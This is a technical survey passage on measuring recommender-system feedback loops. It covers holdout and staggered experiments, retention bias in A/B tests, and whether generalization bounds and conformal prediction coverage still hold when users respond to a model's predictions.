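*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a holdout of the first kind that Netflix ran on about 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%, and these effects were stable or growing. The updates also spread viewing over more titles, lowering a standard index of concentration by 1.2%.

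This result measures the effect of about two months of engineering work, not b. Both groups had used Netflix's recommender before the test, so the comparison cannot show what people would watch without a recommender. It also cannot show whether any single update caused the gain.

Random exposure can reveal how a recommender reacts to new data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a one-week campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a random tenth of users, stopping for each user once they had received one of the videos. About 18% of the users in this group received one, compared with 2% of the others.

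The reminders increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign, and use remained higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned this from their responses and then showed them more. Random assignment shows that the boost caused the increase, but viewers could also have become more interested in celebrities. The platform could help separate these explanations by giving a third group the boost but keeping that group's responses out of the training data.

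A staggered release separates the effect of a new model from outside drift. Suppose a music service gives a new model to a random half of its listeners in January and to the rest in April. By March, daily listening has risen from 60 minutes to 66 in the January group and to 62 in the April group. Outside drift accounts for 2 of the 6 extra minutes in the January group, and the new model accounts for the other 4. If the January group still listens more in May, when everyone has the new model, the difference comes from its three extra months of exposure.

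This comparison goes wrong if the groups share training data, because the old model then also learns from people who use the new one. The groups may also share items, so if one group discovers a song and makes it popular, the other group's recommender will probably start to play it. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) addresses this by dividing the catalogue along with the users, for example by letting 5% of users explore 5% of the items. This keeps the ratio of users to items the same as in a full release, in which everyone explores the whole catalogue. The design can then measure how many new items find an audience within three months, which a test that divides only the users would miss.

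Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that separating the training data can make the test differ from the eventual release. A model trained on 5% of users may perform worse simply because it has less data, so the control group's model should train on an equally small share.

### Why short A/B tests mislead when users leave

An A/B test on existing users measures a new model on the audience that the old one attracted and kept. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* shows how much the test's result can differ from the new model's long-run performance.

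Suppose 100 mainstream and 100 niche listeners join a service every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals 1 minus the quality of its recommendations. Quality is 0.90 for mainstream listeners, so a tenth of them leave each month and their number settles at 100 / 0.10 = 1,000. Quality is 0.80 for niche listeners, so their number settles at 100 / 0.20 = 500. A new model then raises mainstream quality to 0.92 and cuts niche quality to 0.60.

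| Time | Mainstream listeners | Niche listeners | All listeners | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.867 |
| Just after it | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.813 |
| 3 months later | 1,055 | 304 | 1,359 | 0.848 |
| 12 months later | 1,158 | 251 | 1,409 | 0.863 |
| Long run | 1,250 | 250 | 1,500 | 0.867 |

Average quality and the number of listeners both drop at first and then recover completely, but half of the niche audience has gone. An operator who watches only these two figures could conclude that people had got used to the new model. Average quality has to recover here because in the long run as many people leave each month as join. With 200 people joining each month and 1,500 listeners, the average share who leave each month must be 13.3%, whatever the mix of listeners.

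Separate figures for each group show the loss within a month. The share of niche listeners who leave each month doubles from 20% to 40%. With 100 arriving each month, their number will eventually settle at 100 / 0.40 = 250. The operator should therefore report arrivals, departures and quality separately for each group, and forecast each group's size before averaging across groups.

A short test can also make a harmful change look good. In one simulation from *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, a new algorithm raised quality for poorly served users from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowered it for well-served users from 0.75 to 0.70. In the first period, average quality rose from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users who left fell from 14.1% to 13.6%. In the long run, average quality fell to 0.611 and the service had 3.5% fewer users. The number of users stayed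 above its old level until the seventh period, so even a test of several periods could have missed the decline.

The small loss for well-served users matters so much because they normally stay a long time. A slightly higher chance of leaving shortens their stay considerably, but the effect on the total number of users takes many periods to appear.

The forecast for each group is less reliable if the group mixes loyal and less loyal people. The less loyal leave sooner, so current users are on average more loyal than newcomers. Following each month's newcomers separately corrects for this. Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests also miss people who don't visit during the test. These may be the people closest to leaving.

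### How much return rates vary anyway

Even when the model doesn't change, people return to a service more often in some weeks than in others. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *AURO* that the share of a short-video platform's users who came back the next day averaged about 70% in one week and 81% in another. They found no clear pattern in how user behaviour changed between days or hours.

The effects that operators look for are far smaller than the ordinary differences in return rate between weeks, so they can learn almost nothing about a model by comparing return rates before and after its release. Xue and colleagues tested their new recommendation method for two weeks on a platform with about 25 million daily active users. It raised the seven-day return rate by 0.138 per thousand compared with an earlier method, with a stated uncertainty of 0.089 per thousand. The ordinary difference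 between two weeks was hundreds of times larger.

A control group that uses the service in the same weeks removes the variation that affects everyone, but chance differences between the groups remain. If about 75% of users return, an operator needs roughly 30,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point on a given day. Detecting a tenth of that difference requires a hundred times as many users, about 3 million per group. Measuring over several days reduces these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of days, because the same people tend to return every day.

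A small service therefore cannot detect small changes in retention. It can look for large changes in particular groups of users, or use a more sensitive measure, such as how often people skip songs, after checking that this measure predicts retention.

### What long experiments have found

Sigerson and colleagues gathered the experience of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Typical tests last between three days and three months. The experts largely agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run ones. Netflix's records support this, since in 95% of 200 tests the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

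The experts said reversals are more common with changes to the signals a platform uses to judge the quality or relevance of content, certain tests of prices, and aggressive selling in games, which raises revenue at first but drives players away. The table lists some of the published cases that Sigerson and colleagues collected, including two in which the effect kept its sign but changed in size.

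| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
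| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% in a test of over a year |
| Pandora varied its number of advertisements | Measurable effect after two months | Up to more than twice as large after a year |

These cases fit the idea that poor content holds attention for a while but eventually drives people away. However, reversals make better stories than ordinary results, so they are probably overrepresented in published work. Companies also stop tests with very large early effects, so most long-run evidence is about moderate changes.

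Two months is also too short to show the full effect of some feedback loops. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the rest follows at the same rate, a two-week test detects less than 30% of the eventual effect and a two-month test about 75%. The Netflix figure therefore shows that two-week tests predict two-month results well, but not that they predict results after several years.

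Recent published tests are not much longer. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a test on Pinterest that ran for about two months in 2025 with 12 million users in each group. The test used a model trained to predict which saved posts people would come back to, and the model raised clicks on such posts by 0.95% to 1.42%. The gain was larger for returns within a week than for returns on the same day, so measuring only the first day would have understated it.

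When an operator can't wait to measure a long-run effect, the short-run effect on the outcome it cares about is usually a good guide. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate forecasts often do no better. Forecasts fitted to ordinary usage data can be misleading because people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month test at Pandora, such forecasts were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

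Even a few long experiments can help show which short-run measures to trust, but the results may hold only for changes similar to those tested. Suppose people who are active after a week tend to be active after two months. A team could still raise activity on day seven by sending everyone a notification that day, which would improve the short-run measure without giving people a reason to stay.

### What simulations can replace

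A simulation can run years of retraining in minutes, and the operator knows the true value of b, having chosen it. The operator can therefore test a measurement method in simulation before using it on real people, as Wager and colleagues did. Simulations can also show how long an experiment must last and whether a remedy works under its designers' assumptions. If it fails even then, there is little point in trying it on users.

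A simulation cannot measure how strongly real people respond. Xue and colleagues made a rare comparison by testing the same methods in a simulator and on a live platform. In the simulator, the share of users who returned the next day rose from 76.5% with the earlier method to 82.4% with theirs. The live gain of 0.138 per thousand was several hundred times smaller. The two tests used different measures of return, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The method that did best in the simulator also came out ahead in the live test, though the live differences between methods were small compared with their uncertainty.

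Simulated forecasts are also only as precise as the measurements behind them. If an experiment puts b between 0.84 and 0.96, the stable point without a penalty could be anywhere from 6 to 25 times the stable signal, and more simulation won't narrow that range. With a penalty of d = 1, the same range of b gives a stable point between 0.86 and 0.96 times the stable signal. An operator who cannot measure b precisely can therefore make the system's long-run behavior predictable by choosing a stronger penalty.

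## Deciding which statistical guarantees still hold

A statistical guarantee limits how wrong a model can be on new cases. Most guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and deployment can break this assumption on the first day. Some guarantees then still hold in a weaker form, and a few don't require the assumption.

### What the ordinary proofs assume

A generalization bound limits the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its risk on the population that supplied the data. In a simple version, every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses among N candidate models using n independent examples. With probability 1 − δ, the gap for every candidate is at most

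√( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this is 0.023.

The proof first shows that, for one model chosen in advance, the average of many independent losses is very likely to be close to the population average. It then adds up the chances that this fails for each of the N models. Both steps assume a single population. But when people respond to predictions, each of the 1,000 candidates would produce its own population, and the training data comes from the population under an earlier model. The bound still holds for that earlier population. For the population under the new model, the operator has to add the total variation distance between the two, which could easily be larger than 0.023.

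The proof for conformal prediction relies on ranking errors by size. Suppose the operator takes 99 listeners whom the model has not trained on and records the size of the model's error for each. If a new listener comes from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. A range that extends by that 90th smallest error on either side of the prediction therefore contains the true value 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

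This argument holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Retraining can break this condition, which is why the old range for our song contained only about 66% of listening times after the song moved up the screen. Calibrating on the training data also breaks it, because a model fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tried this shortcut in a simulation in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, and coverage failed completely.

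### Calibrating after the model is fixed

Mahrous and Di Pietro study whether coverage can hold at the stable point. They describe the feedback by its sensitivity, L, the most that the data's distribution can change, in total variation distance, when the model changes by one unit. They use total variation because, unlike the earth mover's distance in the convergence condition, it limits the change in the probability of every event, including the event that a range contains the true value.

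In their lending example, a bank approves applicants whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is above a cutoff, and a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by a fixed amount. Moving the cutoff affects only applicants with scores between the old and new cutoffs. If a loan changes the chance by 20 percentage points and at most 3% of applicants fall within any score range of width 0.01, L is 0.2 × (0.03 / 0.01) = 0.6.

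The method depends on the order of the steps. The operator first fixes the model and deploys it, then gathers a new calibration sample under that model, and only then sets the width of the ranges. With a target of 90%,

coverage at the stable point ≥ 90% − L × distance to the stable point

The calibration sample and the new cases both come from the deployed model's data, so the rank argument gives at least 90% coverage on that data. The data at the stable point differs from it by at most L times the distance between the deployed model and the stable point, and coverage cannot fall by more than that amount. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.04, coverage at the stable point is at least 88%.

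The loss occurs only if the operator keeps using the same ranges while the system is still settling. Recalibrating after every deployment gives the full 90% for the current model, whatever L is. This assumes that people have finished responding when the operator gathers the calibration sample, and that outside drift stays small until the next sample.

### The limit at L = 1

If L is 1 or more, no method can promise 90% coverage at the stable point for every system with that sensitivity, unless it sometimes gives answers that exclude nothing. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this by constructing two systems that look almost alike. In a music version of their example, each system's model predicts the share of listeners who finish a track. In the first system, the actual share is 0.1 percentage points above the prediction, capped at 99.9%. In the second, it is 0.1 points below the prediction, with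 a minimum of 0.1%. The first system is stable only at 99.9% and the second only at 0.1%.

The method has to answer "finishes" at the first stable point and "does not finish" at the second, so it must determine which system it is in. This is difficult because the two systems' finishing rates never differ by more than 0.2 points under the same model. A large enough sample would reveal the difference, but a gap a tenth as large would require about ten times as much data, so no fixed amount is enough for every such pair of systems. In a simulation of this construction with 5,000 or more samples, the method nearly always returned both answers, which is always correct but gives the operator no information.

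The theorem describes the worst of all systems with a given L, which may not be the operator's system. If the actual share were either 5 points above or 5 points below a prediction of 50%, a sample of 400 listeners would be enough to tell which about 98% of the time. The stable point may also take too long to reach to matter. Starting from 50%, the first system would need 499 retrainings to reach 99.9%, which is more than 41 years of monthly retraining. In the meantime, the operator can still recalibrate for each deployed model.

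L is also a maximum over all pairs of models, so a system can have a high L because of one sensitive cutoff and respond weakly everywhere else. Its value also depends on the units of the predictions. If a model predicts minutes, L would be 60 times as large if the operator measured predictions in hours. For a yes-or-no outcome, total variation distance is the difference in probability, so L equals the feedback strength b if the response is linear. Mahrous and Di Pietro use b in place of L in their simulations with numerical outcomes, and an operator can do the same.

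If the feedback is too strong, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening it by limiting how much the predictions affect decisions, because more data would not help. Another option is to use calibrated probabilities, and they cite a 2025 result by Juan Perdomo that predicted probabilities can match observed frequencies across many groups, however strongly people respond to the predictions. But a calibrated forecast of 70% still leaves both outcomes possible.

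### The extra data that feedback requires

When L is below 1, a guarantee at the stable point is possible but needs more data. Suppose two systems have finishing rates that differ by 1 percentage point under every model. Retraining amplifies the difference, so their stable rates differ by 1 / (1 − L) points, which is 2 points at L = 0.5 and 10 points at L = 0.9. To estimate the stable rate as precisely as it could without this amplification, the operator has to measure the rate under each model twice or 10 times as precisely. That takes 4 or 100 times as much data, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

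The general factor is 1 / (1 − L)². Mahrous and Di Pietro achieve this factor, up to logarithmic terms, with a method that retrains until the model has nearly settled, averages the later models, deploys the average and calibrates on new data. This method requires a loss with positive curvature. Their method for other losses can need up to 1 / (1 − L)³ times as much data, which is 8 times at L = 0.5 and 1,000 times at L = 0.9.

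In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the sample needed to keep coverage within 2 points of the target was about 107 / (1 − L)² + 97. That is about 200 without feedback (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is 2.6 times, rather than the 4 times that 1 / (1 − L)² alone would give, because the constant term of 97 does not depend on feedback. The theory predicts a hundredfold increase at L = 0.9, which is outside the range of this fit.

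They also tested the method on a public set of credit records, Give Me Some Credit, with simulated applicants who changed their details in response to the model. As this manipulation grew stronger, ranges calibrated on the original records fell well below 90% coverage but kept nearly the same width, so a lender could not have told from them that coverage had fallen. The new method's coverage stayed close to 90%, and its ranges became much wider. However, the new method both retrained the model and calibrated on new data, and the new calibration alone might have restored most of the coverage.

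*Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts a decision threshold to keep the expected loss below a limit throughout retraining. This suits an operator who cares more about how much harm errors do than about coverage.

### From existing users to potential users

A service often tries a model on some users before releasing it to everyone, and both groups may change their behavior in response to the model. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive generalization bounds for this situation in *Performative Learning Theory*. Their example is a navigation app that tests a model in San Francisco and then releases it across the Bay Area.

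When only the test users respond, the bound has a sampling part, which shrinks as the number of test users grows, and a feedback part. In the simplest case, the feedback part is proportional to

share of test users whose data changed × (1 + r + r² + …)

with one term in the brackets for each retraining on changed data. The factor r combines how strongly the data responds to the model and how strongly the model responds to the data. After 12 such retrainings, the sum in brackets is about 2 if r is 0.5, 12 if r is 1, and 257 if r is 1.5.

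Adding test users does not reduce the feedback part if the same share of them respond. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning from it. A job centre that sends more of its clients to training helps more people, but its records then provide less evidence of how new clients would do without training.

When both groups respond to the predictions, the worst case is that test users confirm them and everyone else does the opposite. For example, test users might play whatever the new model ranks first while other users avoid it, so the model would look accurate in the test but predict poorly after release.

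Rodemann and colleagues calculate the bound using records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed. With 95% confidence, the model's loss on the population exceeds its training loss by at most 0.30, of which 0.01 comes from sampling and 0.29 from feedback. The loss is log loss, for which a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.69, so the bound is very loose even though so few records changed. Rodemann and colleagues had no record of past predictions, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with a model, and they present the figures only as an illustration.

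They also prove that the first model has the tightest bound, and for that reason they recommend using it, together with what later rounds reveal about how many people respond. The bound assumes very little about how people respond, so each retraining adds to the error it must allow for, even when retraining makes the model more accurate, as it did in the song example.

For a running service, the most doubtful assumption is that the first test users are a random sample of the population. Existing users chose the service and stayed with it, so they may differ from potential users even before anyone responds to a model. To use the bound, the operator would have to recruit test users at random from everyone it hopes to serve. It could then measure their loss after the release, which would be more informative than a bound of 0.30.

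### When only accepted cases have outcomes

Even if a lender recruits applicants at random, it does not learn whether the ones it rejects would have repaid. Any guarantee it calculates from observed repayments therefore covers only the kind of applicant it accepts.

Valdrighi and colleagues show how far wrong retraining can go in this situation, even if people do not respond to the model. In a loan version of their example, 90% of applicants are type A, 10% are type B, and all of them would repay. The model has a single setting, which can only raise the predicted chance of repayment for type B and lower it for type A by the same amount. With data on every applicant, retraining would set it to zero, giving everyone a 50% chance. But at any setting above zero, the lender accepts only type B. They all repay, so the lender sees a perfect repayment rate, and retraining moves the setting to its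 maximum, where the model gives type A the lowest chance of repayment it can. The example is artificial, because this model could never rate both types highly.

The remedy of Valdrighi and colleagues uses the rejected applicants' details, which the lender has. For each rejected applicant, the lender states a range that should contain the true chance of repayment, and training uses an upper limit on the expected loss across that range. Suppose the model predicts 80% for an applicant whose true chance is between 60% and 90%. The expected log loss is 0.36 if the true chance is 90% and 0.78 if it is 60%. Training uses 1.28 because the formula combines the losses at the two ends into one smooth function, which is always higher than either loss. For accepted applicants, training uses their actual outcomes.

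The ranges are calculated from similar applicants whom the lender has accepted at some time. If the chance of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, and accepted applicants 0.4 units away from a rejected applicant repay 30% of the time, the rejected applicant's chance of repayment is between 24% and 36%. These limits assume that the model affects anyone's chance of repayment only by changing their details. Valdrighi and colleagues also give a version without this assumption.

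The theorem guarantees that the model eventually stays within a fixed distance of the stable point that complete data would give, though it may keep changing within that distance. The distance is at most the largest error that the ranges cause in one retraining, divided by 1 minus the convergence ratio. With a ratio of 0.9, this limit is ten times that error.

In a lending simulation with 400 retrainings, the ranges for rejected applicants narrowed to an average width of 8 percentage points. The method came closer to the stable point than the alternatives that also lacked full outcomes, and its loss nearly matched that of a lender who saw every outcome. Assuming 50% too much or too little variation between similar applicants left the loss at 0.336. Assuming too little brought the model closer to the stable point, but the true chances may then lie outside the ranges, and the proof no longer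 applies.

The lender cannot learn the right amount of variation from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group that the lender had accepted at random. Accepting applicants at random costs the lender money in defaults, but it also lets the lender check the model's accuracy on the people it normally rejects.

### Keeping average coverage under any shift

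Adaptive conformal methods make no assumption about where the data comes from. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known one, which corrects the ranges after every outcome. The operator keeps a working error rate that starts at the target, say 10%, and determines the width of the next range. After each outcome,

new working rate = old working rate + step × (10% − miss)

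where a miss counts as 100% if the true value fell outside the range and as 0 otherwise. With a step of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the ranges, and each hit raises it by 0.05 points. The changes cancel if one outcome in ten is a miss.

The proof relies on the working rate staying within fixed limits. If the rate falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, so the next outcome is a hit and the rate rises. If it goes above 100%, the range is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the rate falls. This limits the rate's total change, and therefore how far the number of misses can differ from a tenth of all outcomes. With these settings, the difference is at most 181. After 1,000 outcomes, average coverage could still be as low as 72%, but after 100,000 it must be within 0.2 points of 90%. This holds whether the shift is caused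 by the system itself or by outside changes.

Gibbs and Candès applied the method to daily swings in share prices. Ordinary ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two years, varied no more than would be expected by chance.

The guarantee covers only the average. If 80% of listeners are mainstream and have 95% coverage, the niche 20% can have 70% coverage and the average is still 90%. Eleven months at 95% and one at 35% also average 90%. Bastani and colleagues point out that a method could reach the target by giving a range containing every possible value nine times in ten and an empty range otherwise. When they put share-price data in a deliberately difficult order, the adaptive method came close to doing this, with a range that included every possible value on most days.

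Their own method guarantees coverage for each group that the operator names in advance, even if the groups overlap, and does so separately for wide and narrow ranges. In a test with 20 overlapping groups of trading days, it met the target for the groups, but the adaptive method did not. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups, since a group with a hundredth of the cases has about ten times the error. If a group's members leave the service, they supply no more outcomes, so no method can correct their ranges.

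A method can also achieve high coverage by including so many possible answers that its output is useless. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, the adaptive method raised coverage by 72 percentage points in one task with 459 possible answers. To do so, it had to include between 74% and 89% of them, or at least 340 per case.

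Controlling average coverage very tightly makes coverage at each moment less accurate, even when the data are stable. After a million outcomes, the number of misses from perfectly calibrated ranges would typically differ from the target by about 300 through chance. The method of Gibbs and Candès allows a difference of only 181, so it has to keep widening and narrowing the ranges to make up for past luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the permitted error in average coverage shrinks faster than 1 / √(number of outcomes). With a looser limit, the operator can use ordinary conformal prediction and intervene only when the count of misses is about to cross the limit. On stable data, this keeps coverage at each moment about as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction does.

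Most adaptive methods also require data on every outcome, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes. A lender that sees repayments only from accepted applicants would correct the ranges only for those applicants. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a coverage guarantee when each outcome is observed only with a fixed probability. A lender could meet this condition by accepting applicants for calibration at random, regardless of the model's predictions.

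### Checking the assumptions

To check whether a guarantee still holds, the operator needs new outcomes, gathered under the current model from a random sample of the people the guarantee is meant to cover. Inputs are available immediately, but comparing them is not enough. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that the most dangerous shift is one that the inputs do not reveal, and feedback from rankings often causes this kind of shift, as in the song example. If the mix of users has changed but each kind of user behaves as before, the operator can restore coverage by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current users. In the benchmark, however, this method gave no answer for up to 76% of cases.

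| Guarantee | What it assumes | How to check it | What is left if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss is close to risk (generalization bound) | Training data and new cases come from the same source | Measure the loss on a random sample after deployment | A bound for the old population, and the measured loss for the new one |
| 90% coverage for the deployed model | The operator calibrated on data gathered under this model, and the data has not moved since | Count misses on later cases | 90% minus the total variation distance between the old and new data |
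| 90% coverage at the stable point | L is below 1 and the model is close to the stable point | Estimate the feedback strength and see whether successive models still differ | Coverage for the model in place, if the operator recalibrates after each deployment |
| A model tested on some users will work for all | Test users are a random sample, and responses stay within known limits | Recruit some non-users at random and count how many people's data changes | Results for the test users only |
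| Worst-case training stays near the stable point | Retraining with all outcomes would converge, and the ranges contain the true chances for rejected cases | Accept a small random group and compare their outcomes with the ranges | Accuracy on accepted cases only |
| Average coverage approaches 90% over time | The operator sees every outcome | Count missing outcomes, and track coverage by group and month and the width of the ranges | Coverage for cases with outcomes, or for everyone if outcomes are missing purely at random and the method allows for it |
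| 90% coverage in each named group | The operator named the groups in advance, and each supplies enough outcomes | Count outcomes and misses in each group | Average coverage across all current users |
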